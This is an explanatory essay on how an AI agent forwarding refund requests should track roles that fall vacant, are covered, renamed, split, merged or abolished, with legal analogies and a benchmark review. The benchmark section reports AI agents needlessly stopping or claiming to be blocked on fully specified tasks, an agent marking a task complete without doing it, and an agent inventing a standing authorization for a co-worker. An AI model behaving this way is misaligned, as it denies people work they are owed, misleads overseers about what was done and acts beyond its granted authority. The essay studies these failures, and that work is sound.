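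The government argued that the indictments Halligan obtained were valid even if she was not the US attorney, because any "attorney for the government" can obtain and sign one. Whether or not that argument succeeds in court, the same reasoning can sometimes apply at the shop. If Omar's own limit were $1,000, he could approve the $800 refund without being acting lead, and a mistake in his appointment would not matter for that request. The mistake would still matter if the company required the team lead's approval as a second check on his work.

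### Start dates, end dates and renewals

An acting appointment should have a start date and an end date, and the agent should store both. If Marta announces on 20 October that Omar will act from 3 November, requests that arrive before then still belong to Ines. Near the end of the appointment, the agent should go by when Omar will decide rather than when it sends the request. If he takes three days to answer and his appointment ends tomorrow, the agent should probably hold a non-urgent request until Ines can decide it.

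Some appointments end with an event instead of a date, such as when Ines returns or when the company finds a new lead. An agent can find it hard to notice when this happens, because Ines may come back a week early or work two mornings a week before she returns fully. The agent can ask Marta to confirm the handover and, until then, check once a month that Omar is still acting.

The reason for an acting appointment can also change during it. Suppose Ines resigns in January, so Omar is now acting in a vacant role rather than covering for an absent lead. Under section 33A of the Australian Act, he can generally continue until the appointer decides otherwise, someone fills the vacancy or the vacancy has lasted 12 months. But this is subject to any circumstances written into the appointment. If Marta wrote "acting lead until we have a permanent lead", Omar can continue. If she wrote "acting lead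 during Ines's leave", his authority may have ended with the leave, and the agent should ask her.

Replacing an acting officer doesn't necessarily restart the time limit. The 210 days under the US Vacancies Act run from the start of the vacancy. If a covered post fell vacant on 3 November 2026, the period would end on 1 June 2027, even for an acting officer who took over in April. The 12 months in section 33(4) of the Australian Act also run from the vacancy. However, the limit in section 33A for someone appointed to act in a vacant office applies to each appointee.

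Most companies have no legal limit on how long an acting holder can serve. If a company sets its own limit, the agent should record whether it applies to the vacancy or to each person. If there is no limit, an acting lead who is still there after a year may have become the permanent lead without anyone updating the directory. The agent should ask Marta about this and keep sending him refunds in the meantime.

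### When Ines comes back

On 3 March, new requests should go to Ines again. The agent should take more care with requests it has already sent to Omar. If he has decided 51 of the 60 it has sent him since November, those decisions should normally stand. If a customer he refused in February tries again in March, the agent can send the new message to Ines, but it should include Omar's refusal and reasons.

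Suppose Omar hasn't started on five of the nine open requests. The agent can withdraw those and then assign them to Ines. For three others, he has asked the customers for photographs of damaged goods and is waiting for replies. It may be easier for him to finish collecting the evidence, but his limit is $500 again, so Ines has to approve anything larger. If he has promised a customer an answer by Friday, she needs to know that too.

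The ninth item is a complaint that Ines was rude to a customer in October. Omar received it because the agent sends complaints about payments staff to the team lead. If the agent returned every open item to the permanent holder, Ines would receive a complaint about herself. The agent should leave the complaint with Omar if he still has authority to handle it, and otherwise send it to Marta. It should also keep Ines from seeing the complaint in a shared list of open items.

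The agent can send Ines and Omar one message about the other eight requests: "These five requests are now with Ines. Omar is waiting for photographs on these three. Please tell me if you want to divide them differently." The agent should wait for both to acknowledge it, because Omar may have paid a refund that morning without recording it. If he mistakenly approves one of the returned requests after his appointment has ended, the agent should hold the payment and ask Ines to confirm it.

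### When is the acting lead enough?

The agent can usually send Omar information and routine work once it has good evidence that he is covering for Ines. It doesn't need proof of a formal appointment to tell him about a faulty product or ask him to check a customer's card details. For a decision, Omar's answer counts as the lead's if his appointment is current and his limit covers the amount.

A few requests should wait for Ines, the permanent lead, even if Omar has full authority. Before her leave, Ines may have promised a customer that she would review the case herself, or the head of customer service may have asked for her by name because she negotiated the supplier's contract. If waiting would harm the customer, the agent can ask the head of customer service whether Omar may take the case instead.

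When only Omar's approval limit is unclear, the agent can send him the request to prepare and ask the finance director whether Omar may approve it. Omar can then check the order while the agent waits for the director's answer. If the refund is due that day, the agent should name Marta as the alternative approver, provided she has the authority and no part in the request.

If Marta calls Omar the acting lead and the finance director denies it, the agent shouldn't use their job titles to decide who is right. It can keep sending Omar work that he could do whether or not he is acting lead, hold the payments that depend on the disputed power, and ask Marta and the director to agree on an approver. If they can't agree before a refund is due, the agent should take the request to someone with authority over both of them.

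## What if the role is renamed, split, merged or abolished?

On 1 February, the company changes Ines's title from "payments team lead" to "head of customer refunds". She keeps her staff, her work and her $2,000 limit. The next morning a customer asks for an $800 refund, and the agent finds no payments team lead in the directory. If it treats the role as vacant, it will send the request to Marta, although Ines is at her desk and expects it.

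Suppose the company also sets up a team to pay its suppliers, calls it the payments team, and hires Greta to lead it. The directory again lists exactly one payments team lead, so the agent sends the $800 request to Greta, who doesn't handle refunds.

Both mistakes come from title-following, in which the agent sends a matter to whoever holds the title in the instruction. In function-following, the agent sends it to whoever now does the relevant work, whatever their title, and in both cases that is Ines. Title-following is still right when the task depends on the title. If the agent's job is to invite the payments team lead to a monthly meeting of all team leads, it should invite Greta.

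The mistake with Greta is probably more dangerous, because an agent that gets an empty search result at least has a reason to investigate. When the name next to a title changes, the agent should check that the new person's job still includes refunds before sending her anything.

### What a permanent identifier fixes

A company can give each role an identifier, such as P-114, that stays the same when the title changes. If the agent stored P-114 with its instruction in November, it finds Ines in February under her new title. Greta's role has a different identifier, so the agent doesn't confuse the two.

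This depends on how the personnel department uses the identifiers. Somebody may reuse P-114 for Greta's job because that number already has an approved salary budget. Even a well-kept identifier stays with the position, and the work can move to a different one.

| What the company does | Lookup by title | Lookup by identifier | Function-following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renames Ines's role | Nobody | Ines | Ines |
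| Renames it and gives the old title to Greta | Greta | Ines | Ines |
| Moves refunds to Omar, but leaves Ines's role and title alone | Ines | Ines | Omar |
| Splits the role between Ines and Omar | Nobody, or whoever kept the title | Nobody, or whoever kept the identifier | Ines or Omar, depending on the refund |

The Organization Ontology, a standard vocabulary from the web standards body W3C, lets organizations publish their structure as data. It represents a position as a "post", which exists whether or not anyone fills it. The data can show who holds a post, which unit it belongs to and which other post it reports to, so the agent can still find the post above a vacant one.

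The ontology also has a "change event" for a merger or a complete restructuring. The new organization gets its own identifier, and the event links it to the one it came from. Personnel changes and minor internal changes don't count as change events. If the shop split its payments team, the event could link the original team to the two resulting ones. An agent that found the old team closed could follow the links to each new team and look up its lead.

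But these links connect organizations, not posts. A company may treat a post as an organization and so record its split. Otherwise, the agent has to infer that the new leads succeed the old one. The event also doesn't specify which successor took which work. The company could record that with another property, "purpose", for which W3C suggests "remit" as an alternative name.

The links can also be wrong. The UK's Department for Education grew out of an earlier department for children and schools, but the standard's own example lists the newer department as the original. An agent that trusted the links would send letters to a department that no longer exists. W3C's *Org Errata* records an error in this example.

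### How Australian law follows the work

Renaming is the easiest case. Under section 25B of Australia's Acts Interpretation Act, an office renamed by an Act continues under its new name "so that its identity is not affected". References to the old name become references to the new one, except for matters before the change. If Marta announces Ines's new title, the agent can likewise substitute it without asking anyone and leave its old log entries alone.

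Section 25B also covers an Act that alters a body's constitution, meaning how it is made up. The body keeps its powers, and any legal proceedings involving it continue. By analogy, a payments team that gains three clerks and a new manager is still the payments team, and its open refunds don't need a new recipient.

Governments also move work between ministers. In section 19, "the Minister" means whoever administers the provision on the day in question, so the term refers to the new minister once the work moves. The same is true of "the Minister responsible for the environment", which means a minister in charge of the department that deals with the matter.

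When an Act refers to a minister by a specific title, who that means today depends on whether that minister administered the Act when it began. Suppose a mining Act mentions the Minister for Industry, who administered it when it began, and the Minister for Resources administers it now. The reference is to the Minister for Resources, even if there is still a Minister for Industry. If the Minister for Industry didn't administer the Act when it began, and appears in it only because someone has to consult her, the reference is to whoever has that title today, unless an official order has substituted someone else. In both cases, another minister who administers the department that deals with the same matters may also qualify.

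The refund agent can make the same distinction. The refund instruction should apply to whoever now does the work, and the invitation to the team leads' meeting should go to whoever now holds the title.

Section 19A applies similar rules to departments. If an Act mentions "the Secretary of the Department", the reader first works out which department deals with the matter and then who its secretary is. The agent can likewise find the team that handles refunds and then look up its lead.

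Readers of Australian statutes can do this because the government issues an Administrative Arrangements Order, which lists the matters each department deals with and the laws each minister administers. Many companies probably have no equivalent, so their agents have to combine announcements, spending limits and the categories in the customer service software, none of which covers everything. A spending limit, for example, shows that Omar may approve a refund but not that refunds are his job.

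Section 19C covers agreements that the Australian government has entered into. It applies after the government abolishes or renames an authority mentioned in an agreement, changes that authority's work, or otherwise makes the reference inappropriate. A reference to a minister or department then means the one now responsible for the matter. A reference to any other authority, such as a particular office, can mean an authority that now exercises its powers or performs its functions, which may be the original one. If several authorities fit that description after a split, the responsible minister can name one.

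The Governor-General, who represents the Crown, can also replace a reference by an order under section 19B. The order can substitute one or more authorities for all purposes, or only where a provision applies "in a particular respect". It can take effect from a date before it was made. At the shop, the finance director could announce that from 1 February "payments team lead" means Ines for approvals above $500 and Marta in all other cases.

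Section 19B doesn't allow an order merely because the government abolished an authority and immediately created another of the same type with the same name. Presumably the old references carry over. An order is possible if the new authority's work is different, as Greta's is.

Under section 19D, a decision isn't invalid merely because the power to make it has moved to another authority or no longer exists, provided the authority that made it had a "reasonable, but mistaken" belief about whether, when or how the change happened. Suppose refunds for business customers move from Ines to Omar on 1 February, and Ines approves one on 2 February because the announcement gave the wrong date. The company could let her approval stand. It would have less reason to do so if she had read a correct announcement and ignored it. Section 19D covers the authority that acts, so it doesn't excuse a sender from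 checking where to send things.

### Splitting payments into consumer and business

Function-following can be written in the same notation as the role, with w(m, t) as the set of people responsible for matter m at time t. If the set has one member, that person gets the item. If it has several, the agent needs a way to choose, and if it is empty, there is no recipient under function-following. The definition of m should include why the item is being forwarded, since one person may approve refunds while another pays them.

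Suppose the company replaces the payments team with a consumer payments team under Ines and a business payments team under Omar, each of whom can approve up to $2,000. Ines handles a customer who wants $800 back for her home coffee machine, and Omar handles a restaurant's request. If the agent knows how the company divided requests between the two teams, it can sort most of them without help.

Suppose a freelance designer returns an $800 printer that she bought through a business account and used at home. The request belongs to Omar if the company divides refunds by account, and to Ines if it divides them by use. The agent shouldn't send it to both, because both might refund her. It also can't pick either one, as it might if they shared one undivided role, because an approval from the wrong lead may not count. If the agent thinks each is equally likely to be the right lead, and a wrong delivery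 wastes 50 minutes as before, guessing wastes an average of 25 minutes. Asking Marta takes 15 minutes, so it is worthwhile even for this one request, and her answer will also apply to later requests like it.

A public school is harder to place because it orders by letter and pays by invoice, so it has neither a consumer account nor a business account. Ines returns the school's request because a school isn't a consumer, and Omar returns it because it isn't a business. An agent that treats each return as a failed delivery could send the request back and forth for days. After the first return, the agent should ask Marta, who manages both teams, to assign the request and decide who gets schools in future.

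Some work can't be done properly once it is divided. Suppose the old team lead also watched large refunds for signs of a faulty product and investigated any product with ten or more in a month. In March, six consumers and five businesses return the same model of heater. The old lead would have seen all 11 refunds and investigated. Ines sees six and Omar sees five, so neither investigates, although every request went to the right person. One person should see all the large refunds for this purpose. The head of customer service can choose who, and until she does, the agent can send both leads a full list that nobody has to act on.

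### Merging payments with fraud

Suppose instead that the company merges its payments and fraud teams and puts Leila, who used to lead the fraud team, in charge of the merged team. Leila is now responsible for every refund, with no borderline cases, so the agent may conclude that it only has to change one name.

Before the merger, though, the agent also had an instruction to send every approved refund above $500 to the fraud team lead for review before payment. If the agent follows the function, it now sends both steps to Leila. She approves the $800 refund, and the agent then asks her to review her own approval.

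If the old payments lead wrongly approved 10 percent of unjustified refunds and the fraud lead missed 20 percent of those, 2 percent got past both, assuming their mistakes were independent. If Leila also wrongly approves 10 percent and repeats her first judgment when she reviews them, all 10 percent get through. The shop then pays five times as many unjustified refunds, while its records still show two completed steps for each.

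Whenever the agent changes the recipient for one step, it should check whether another step in the same process now goes to the same person. If two people used to handle those steps and Leila would now handle both, the agent can still send her the approval request, but it should hold the payment and ask who will review it. One of Leila's staff would be a weak choice, because he would be checking his boss's approval.

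The new organization chart doesn't show that the company meant to drop the second review, though it may have, perhaps because the review cost more than it saved. Whoever introduced the review, probably the finance director, should decide whether to keep it.

### Abolishing the payments team

The company might also close the payments team without creating a successor. How the agent should respond depends on what happened to the team's work.

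If the announcement moves refunds to the finance department's operations team, function-following leads only to that team's manager. The agent just has to check that she is allowed to approve $800.

If an outside company now makes the payments and the announcement doesn't mention approvals, nobody has taken over approving large refunds. The company will probably pay whatever the shop submits, so if the agent forwards the $800 request there, the customer may get her money without anyone at the shop having agreed to it. The agent should first ask the finance director whose approval large refunds now need.

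The company could also let customer service decide refunds itself. Forwarding may then be unnecessary, because the matter would return to the department that raised it. But the head of customer service shouldn't decide alone to stop the forwarding if it was meant to check her own staff.

Sometimes the function ends with the role. If the shop stops giving goodwill refunds, nobody is responsible for approving them, so the agent has no reason to look for a substitute. It should tell the head of customer service that this part of her instruction no longer applies. It shouldn't refuse the customer on its own, because the customer may have a warranty claim, which would go to a different recipient.

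In the Dutch gas market that Dignum and Dignum describe, an agent looking for the monopolist's successor would have found a trader, a shipper and a local transport manager, but none of them had inherited the job of directing the others.

### How the United States divided its immigration service

The US Justice Department's Immigration and Naturalization Service (INS) processed applications for immigration benefits and citizenship, and it enforced immigration law. On 1 March 2003 it became part of the new Department of Homeland Security, which divided it among three bureaus, as Migration Policy Institute's *Revamped Homeland Security Department to Incorporate INS Duties* describes.

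GAO's *Homeland Security* (2004), a review by the US Government Accountability Office, sets out the division. Citizenship and Immigration Services took over applications.

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) took over investigations, intelligence and detention, and Customs and Border Protection took over border inspections and the Border Patrol. The immigration courts, which had been separate from INS since 1983, stayed in the Justice Department.

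Thousands of older references to INS were now out of date, so Congress wrote a general rule. Under the US Code's *§557. Reference* (2020), a reference in another federal law to an agency or officer whose function has moved counts as a reference to the official or component that received the function. The US Code's *§ 275. Transition* has a similar rule for functions that went to the citizenship bureau, which also covers references in regulations, executive orders, delegations of authority and documents of the old agency.

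Neither rule covers a private lawyer's instructions to an AI agent, but the same reasoning would have worked for many such instructions. If a lawyer had told an agent to send her letters to the INS district director, a letter about a citizenship application would now go to the citizenship bureau, and a letter about a detained client would go to ICE.

INS had 33 district offices, and each director was responsible for applications, detention, inspections, intelligence and investigations. According to GAO, the new department divided this work among 108 offices and units, including 33 district offices of the citizenship bureau. An agent writing about a detained client would still have found a "district office" by searching for that title, but it would have been the wrong office.

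The current regulations still require readers to work out the function. In eCFR's *§ 1.2 Definitions*, as of June 2026, "Service" means one or more of the three bureaus, "as appropriate in the context in which the term appears". "District director" can mean any of seven kinds of official, or another official with the same function, to the extent that each has received the authority. The Justice Department's parallel definition, in Legal Information Institute's *8 CFR § 1001.1*, defines "Commissioner" as the officials who took over the old commissioner's functions.

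Some rules applied to both the immigration courts and the former INS, and the government couldn't separate them in time. The Department of Justice's *Aliens and Nationality; Homeland Security; Reorganization of Regulations* (2003) explains that its asylum rules were so interrelated that "no simple division of jurisdiction is possible". The department temporarily copied them into both sets of regulations. It gave the copies parallel numbers, so the copy of section 208.15 became section 1208.15, and it treated citing the old number as unimportant. Copying works for rules because two agencies can apply the same rule at once, but it would work badly for the designer's printer, which the shop should refund only once.

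The general rule on references also didn't prevent disputes about individual matters. Advocacy groups complained that people with an error on their arrival form didn't know which bureau could correct it. In March 2004, a year after the split, Customs and Border Protection and the citizenship bureau agreed that each would correct its own mistakes and send anyone who came to the wrong office to the right one. The refund agent could ask Ines and Omar for a similar agreement, so that whichever of them receives a misdirected request forwards it to the other instead of returning it to the agent.

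Two bureaus could also claim the same operation. ICE investigators sometimes let smugglers continue under surveillance to reach the people behind them, while the Border Patrol's job was to stop illegal crossings. Investigators told GAO that the Border Patrol had sent extra agents to places where ICE planned these operations, which risked a gunfight between the two. The bureaus drafted guidance that would require the local Border Patrol chief's approval and provide a way to settle disagreements.

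Other matters had a formal recipient that didn't act. One citizenship office had referred 154 cases of suspected fraud to ICE since June 2003 and received no response on their status. ICE gave priority to large fraud rings and had too few investigators for single cases. Meanwhile, the office was giving the applicants temporary work permits or permission to travel. INS had struggled to coordinate fraud cases even before the split put applications and investigations in separate bureaus. An agent that had sent all 154 referrals to ICE would have correctly followed the function to ICE, but should still have told someone that ICE wasn't responding.

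These accounts come from interviews, and GAO did not verify the examples. Most officials were positive about cooperation. Of the 41 senior ICE officials who rated communication with the citizenship bureau's staff, 36 called it good or excellent, often because they had worked with the same people at INS. GAO warned that such relationships end when people retire or resign. Similarly, Ines and Omar may sort out misdirected refunds between themselves, but this arrangement may not continue once they are replaced.

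Old names stayed in the regulations long after INS was abolished. In June 2009, the Federal Register (2009) published another rule to remove references to INS's structure. DHS's later *Immigration Benefits Business Transformation, Increment I; Correction* replaced individual job titles in one provision with the name of the citizenship bureau and left the division of duties to internal guidance.

### When the successor is the wrong recipient

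Congress also protected one of the separations it had created. The US Code's *§ 291. Abolishment of INS* lets the department use its reorganization power within the enforcement bureau or the citizenship bureau, but not to combine the two. Similarly, the Department of Justice says it separated the immigration courts from INS partly to foster independent judgment. If a later reorganization had put the courts under ICE, a lawyer's agent could still have sent every case to a judge, but the judge would have worked for the agency seeking the deportation.

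A company may have a written policy requiring this kind of separation, such as a rule that nobody may both approve and review a refund. The agent should look for such a policy before it accepts a successor, because a merger announcement may not include it.

The new role's mailbox may also have more readers than the old one. Suppose the agent has been sending complaints about payments staff to the team lead's mailbox, which only Ines could read. After the merger, the agent finds an address for Leila's role, but six fraud analysts read that mailbox too. A complaint that one of them misused a customer's card details should go to Leila, but not through that mailbox. The agent should compare who can read mail sent to the new address with who could read mail sent to the old one. If more people can read it now, the agent can write to Leila privately or ask her where to send confidential complaints.

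The new holder may also have interests that the old one didn't. If Omar's bonus depends on how many business customers stay with the shop, he might approve doubtful refunds to keep them happy. If Leila's depends on how much she saves by preventing fraud, she might refuse justified refunds. The company may know about these bonuses and accept the risk, so the agent shouldn't bypass Omar or Leila just because of a bonus. But if the agent learns of a conflict of interest that affects a particular request, such as a refund to a company that Omar's brother owns, it should take that request to Marta.

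### When may the agent infer the successor?

If someone with the right to reorganize the team announces how the work has been reassigned, and one person now does it, the agent can usually infer that this person is the successor. It should still check that the person has the authority the request needs and that the change hasn't removed a safeguard. It can then send the $800 request and mention the new recipient in its next report.

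Without an announcement, the agent has to rely on circumstantial evidence. For example, "payments team lead" may have disappeared from the directory on the day that "head of customer refunds" appeared next to Ines's name. Ines is then very likely the right person to ask, and the agent can send her today's request if the payment system shows that her limit is still $2,000.

The agent should still confirm the inference once. Even if it is 99 percent sure that Ines is the right person, sending her 40 more refunds without asking would waste an expected 20 minutes if nobody corrected a mistake, while asking takes only 15.

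The agent also has to distinguish the person assigned the work from the person who happens to be doing it. After the split, Priya may answer most business refund requests because Omar is busy. The agent can send her a request that only needs processing, if Omar is fine with that. But handling these requests doesn't make her his successor, and she still can't approve more than $200.

Only someone with authority can name a successor when a reorganization leaves a power unassigned, when both new leads claim or reject a matter, or when a merger removes a check. The right person to ask depends on what is missing. Marta can assign schools to Omar's team, but only the finance director can raise his spending limit. The head of customer service can choose who receives her weekly list of refunds, as long as that person is allowed to see the customers' details.

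The reorganization may also remove the person the agent would normally ask. Suppose the company merges customer service into sales, and the head of customer service leaves. Her authority over the instruction came from her job, so whoever now runs customer service can explain, change or withdraw it. If nobody runs it, the agent should go to the manager she reported to and show him the original instruction, because he may not know it exists.

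## How well do current AI agents handle these cases?

Nobody seems to have published a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems) that varies whether a role is vacant, shared, temporarily filled or reorganized. Five searches of the preprint server arXiv, mostly for papers from June 2025 onwards, found none. One could exist elsewhere or under an unfamiliar name, and a company may have run one without publishing it.

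Simulated companies tend to keep roles fixed. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026) has eleven AI agents with one role and one name each, so "customer support specialist" always means the agent called Carlos Mendez. In *From Skills to Talent* (2026), roles can fall vacant because the company of agents removes an agent after repeated bad reviews and flags the gap for recruitment. This setup would be good for testing what happens to a role's messages while it is vacant. *FABRIC* (2025) lists approval scenarios, including one in which an approver is out of the office and requests go to a delegate, but the list doesn't show how well agents handle them.

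The closest evidence comes from tests of separate abilities that the refund agent needs: noticing that it lacks a recipient, finding the right colleague, knowing who may stand in for whom, and dropping an old name.

### Do agents ask when something is missing?

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, took 48 computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions, and made part of each description ambiguous or left it out. They tested five models with four harnesses (the software that supplies a model with information and runs its tools). They ran each version of each task three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. Agents succeeded in 76.5 percent of runs with the full description and far less often without it.

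| Unclear part of the task | Success when ambiguous | Success when missing |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| Context, such as which source to use | 27.8% | 19.4% |
| Constraints, such as what the agent may access | 33.7% | 0.0% |

A vacant role is most like missing context, because the agent knows what to do with the refund request but not where to send it. A spending limit that nobody has mentioned is a missing constraint. When constraints were missing, agents finished 77.5 percent of the tasks, about as many as with full information, but broke a rule in 95 percent of runs. An agent that sends Priya the $800 request without knowing about her $200 limit makes the same kind of mistake. The zero in the table makes the agents look more careless than they were, because Huang and colleagues also counted violations of rules the agents hadn't seen.

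Agents asked a question in only about 9 to 11 percent of the underspecified runs with three of the harnesses, and in 27 percent with the fourth. Nobody answered the questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated the benefit of an answer from runs in which the same agent had full information. By this estimate, answers would have raised success from 12.5 to 36.6 percent when the goal was missing, but only from 0 to 3.2 percent when the constraints were missing, partly because agents rarely asked about constraints. The refund agent is therefore probably more likely to notice that it has no recipient than to notice that its chosen recipient lacks authority.

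Models also differ widely in how often they ask. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models each worked through 100 sessions of underspecified office tasks and could question the user at any time. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52 percent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked, their first question came on average about halfway through their work. For the refund agent that could be too late, because it may already have sent the complaint to someone.

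Some newer models ask for clarification too often. *AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2026) simulated six months at a company and gave an agent access to one employee's mail, chats, calendar and files at a time. The agent had to find and complete the work the employee still owed other people. Across 17 models and 120 tasks, average scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.70 out of 1. Every request contained the details needed for the right answer, such as who should receive a document, but OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol stopped to ask, or reported that it was blocked, in 41 percent of the tasks it attempted. The figure was 55 percent for GPT-6 Luna and 7 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which had the highest overall score.

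In one case, an employee received two requests on the same day to send out invoices, each with its own criteria. GPT-6 Luna treated them as a single contradictory request, asked which criteria applied and sent nothing, although it could have carried out both. A refund agent that made the same mistake might ask whether refunds should go to Ines or Omar, even though the directory shows that Ines handles cards and Omar handles transfers.

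How often an agent asks questions is thus a poor guide to whether it asks at the right time. A useful test needs some cases in which a question is necessary and others in which it wastes someone's time. Neither study tests an instruction that was complete when written but later lost its recipient. The instructions in AM-Bench are incomplete from the start, and the requests in AutoBuddy have no such gap.

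### Do agents find the right colleague?

Agents usually write to the right person when the task names the recipient. *CLASHarness* (2026) tests agents whose work conflicts with that of others, and in each reported case 10 to 14 of the 14 models wrote to the right person. The recipients had names like "Avery_Safety_Officer", so the models didn't have to work out who held the role.

*LM Agents for Coordinating Multi-User Information Gathering* (Jhamtani, Andreas and Van Durme, 2025) made that step harder. Agents had to answer 500 questions by writing to simulated colleagues in organizations of 2 to 20 people. A search tool returned short descriptions of what each person probably knew. In 22 percent of the questions, a description was wrong, and the person it named could only tell the agent who had the information. This is similar to an outdated directory that still lists Tomas, if Tomas answers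 and refers the agent to Ines.

The best agent used GPT-4 Turbo. It contacted 89 percent of the people it needed to, but only 61 percent of those it contacted were necessary, and its answers scored 55 out of 100. Current models would surely do better than these older ones. Mistakes in the test are also less serious than in the refund case, because asking the wrong colleague about student numbers wastes one message, whereas showing the complaint to the wrong colleague could harm the customer.

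The more recent AutoBuddy results show that strong models still sometimes pick the wrong audience. In tasks that involved writing documents or messages, about 21 percent of attempts had the wrong target, for example because the agent left out a recipient or replied in the wrong channel. Claude Opus 5.5 once shared a document with one man instead of the three outside contacts who were meant to get it. Models also mistook other people's work for the employee's. Of the 1,663 items they wrongly listed as the employee's open tasks, 28 percent were requests to a colleague. This was mostly a weakness of smaller models. Claude Haiku 4.5 made this mistake about 71 times per run, while three of the five best models never did.

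### Who may decide for somebody else?

*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing how agents treat delegates. In its simulated chats, an agent promises a team member, say Alice, that it will do something once a condition is met, such as book a room when the agenda is final. An instruction to cancel then comes from Alice, her manager, a colleague she has named to decide for her, another colleague or a bot. Under the researchers' rule, only Alice and her delegate can cancel unless a company policy allows others to. The researchers wrote 1,440 of these episodes, ran six models on them and reported results for 1,080.

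GPT-6.1 Sol never carried out a promise that Alice or her delegate had canceled. But without a written policy, it dropped the promise in 83 percent of runs when an unauthorized colleague told it to, and in every run when the manager did. A one-paragraph policy on who may cancel almost eliminated the mistake when colleagues or bots tried to cancel, and the model consulted Alice instead. The policy helped less with a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, which still carried out 62 percent of the promises that Alice or her delegate had canceled. It often acknowledged the cancellation, then booked the room a few turns later.

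The rank of the person making a report also affected whether GPT-6.1 Sol checked it. Without the policy, it asked Alice for confirmation in 89 percent of runs when a colleague reported that she had canceled, but never when her manager reported it. Similarly, if Marta tells the refund agent that Ines wants Priya to take over the refunds, the agent may not check with Ines.

The policy also required the agent to tell Alice when her delegate canceled. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 88 percent of runs and GPT-6 Luna in 40 percent, while neither ever told her without the policy. These figures are less reliable than the others because the AI model that judged the messages agreed with a human annotator less well on this point than on whether the agent had asked a question. But the difference is so large that the head of customer service probably shouldn't expect to hear about a substitute recipient unless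 she has asked to.

A more general instruction may not work as well. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that with prompting alone, models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to get the missing information. Wei and colleagues' policy may have done better because it specified when to ask and whom to ask.

Their delegates are easy to recognize because Alice appoints them in the same chat, but the refund agent may have to infer from a handbook and old holiday messages that Omar can act for Tomas. An agent can also invent an authorization. In an example from *SEABench* (2026), an agent with a long-term memory saved a "standing" procedure for times when its user, Alice, was offline. It then let her co-worker Carol coordinate a supplier's close-out and confirm budgets without further escalation, although Alice had not confirmed this. One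 example doesn't show how common the problem is, but an agent that sends Omar a single urgent refund could save a note that he handles refunds whenever there is no lead, and follow it a year later.

### When the stored name is out of date

An agent that has sent Tomas a dozen requests may have his name in its memory as well as in the directory. Researchers have tested several ways to keep such memories current. *TEPA* (2026) includes a test with 300 questions about facts that had changed. Answers were correct 89 percent of the time when the memory replaced each old fact with the new one, and 58 percent of the time when it kept adding facts.

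Replacing the stored name works well when Ines succeeds Tomas, but badly in most of the other cases. If Tomas leaves and nobody succeeds him, there is no new name to replace his. If Omar covers for Ines until March, replacing her name with his deletes the record of who gets the refunds afterwards. If Ines and Omar share the role, storing the second name deletes the first. The memory therefore needs to allow an empty entry or two names for a role, and to record the dates of any acting appointment.

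Putting the newest fact first in the search results isn't enough either. In *StaleBench* (2026), timestamps usually brought the current fact to the top, except for the facts that changed most often. Older versions still remained in the results. In one comparison, two memory systems returned the same top result for every question, but the scores of the models that read the results differed by 29.5 and 65.6 points when the dates weren't visible. An agent could therefore write to Tomas even if Ines is at the top of the list and Tomas is two lines below.

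*STALE* (2026) tests agents on changes they have to infer, using 400 scenarios and 1,200 questions. Models that recognized a memory as outdated didn't always act on the new information, and questions worded as if the old fact were still true easily misled them. A customer who writes "Please ask Tomas, your payments lead, about my refund" could mislead the refund agent in this way. Models also had trouble when one change made other memories outdated. When Tomas leaves, for example, his holiday arrangement with Omar may lapse too.

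All three studies score answers to questions. They don't test whether an agent that finds conflicting names investigates before it sends a confidential message.

### One role sees the problem and another has to fix it

*MiniCorp* (Zeng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) simulates an online shop run entirely by AI agents, all using GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent holds one role for the whole run. Its role description covers only the business data it is responsible for and the decisions it may propose, with no procedure, deadline or rule for when to escalate. A chief executive agent approves or rejects the proposals.

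All the agents see the same data, but they have different powers. The quality engineer can diagnose a defective batch, for instance, but only the supply chain role can put it on hold. The two agents developed a direct channel without being told to. The quality engineer passed 704 matters to supply chain, which passed 595 back. Every other busy channel in the company ran through the chief executive.

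The researchers then created ten problems, such as a supplier with many defective units, and ran each twice for eight simulated weeks. They counted a problem as answered if an agent proposed the right action and the chief executive accepted it. This happened in 11 of the 20 runs, and in four more the company did part of what was needed.

In one problem, six products were on the shelf but the shop had switched off their listings as out of stock. The supply lead noticed in the first week and wrote to the demand lead, who could switch them back on but had been paying attention to other things. The demand lead restored all six listings, and the company solved this problem in both runs. In another problem, the shop was advertising products that had sold out. The company paused all 15 listings in one run, but none in the other because the demand lead ignored the request.

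In a more worrying exchange that Zeng and colleagues also describe, the supply lead asked the demand lead to pause 19 listings for products without stock. The demand lead sent detailed replies full of data but never addressed the request, and marked the task as complete without pausing anything. The refund agent therefore has to check whether somebody has approved or refused the refund, because neither a reply from the right person nor a closed ticket is enough to show that.

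Passing work between roles may not have been the main obstacle. In four of the ten problems, the researchers judged a colleague's contribution at least partly irreplaceable. The company answered those problems in 5 of 8 runs and the others in 6 of 12, but with so few runs, the difference could easily be chance. The experiment had no comparison group with an escalation rule, so it can't show whether such a rule would have helped. Every role had exactly one holder throughout, so the agents never had to ask who the demand lead was.

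### A direct test

A researcher could test all of these cases with one standing instruction: "Forward refund requests above $500, and complaints about payments staff, to the payments team lead." In March, the agent would forward a few refund requests to Tomas, the team lead at the time. The researcher would then change the role without telling the agent. In November, the researcher would send the agent either a new refund request, as the low-stakes case, or a complaint, as the high-stakes case.

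The role could be in any of nine states: filled by one person, vacant, filled by someone who is away, shared, covered by an acting lead, renamed, split, merged or abolished. For each state, the company's records could be current, outdated or contradictory. These are examples for five of the states:

| State of the role | Current records | Outdated records | Contradictory records |
|---|---|---|---|
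| Ines has replaced Tomas | Directory names Ines | Directory names Tomas | Directory names Tomas, team page names Ines |
| Vacant | Directory entry reads "vacant" | Directory names Tomas, whose account is closed | Directory names Tomas, job advertisement seeks a new lead |
| Shared by Ines and Omar | Directory names both | Directory names only Ines | Directory names both, handbook mentions a single lead |
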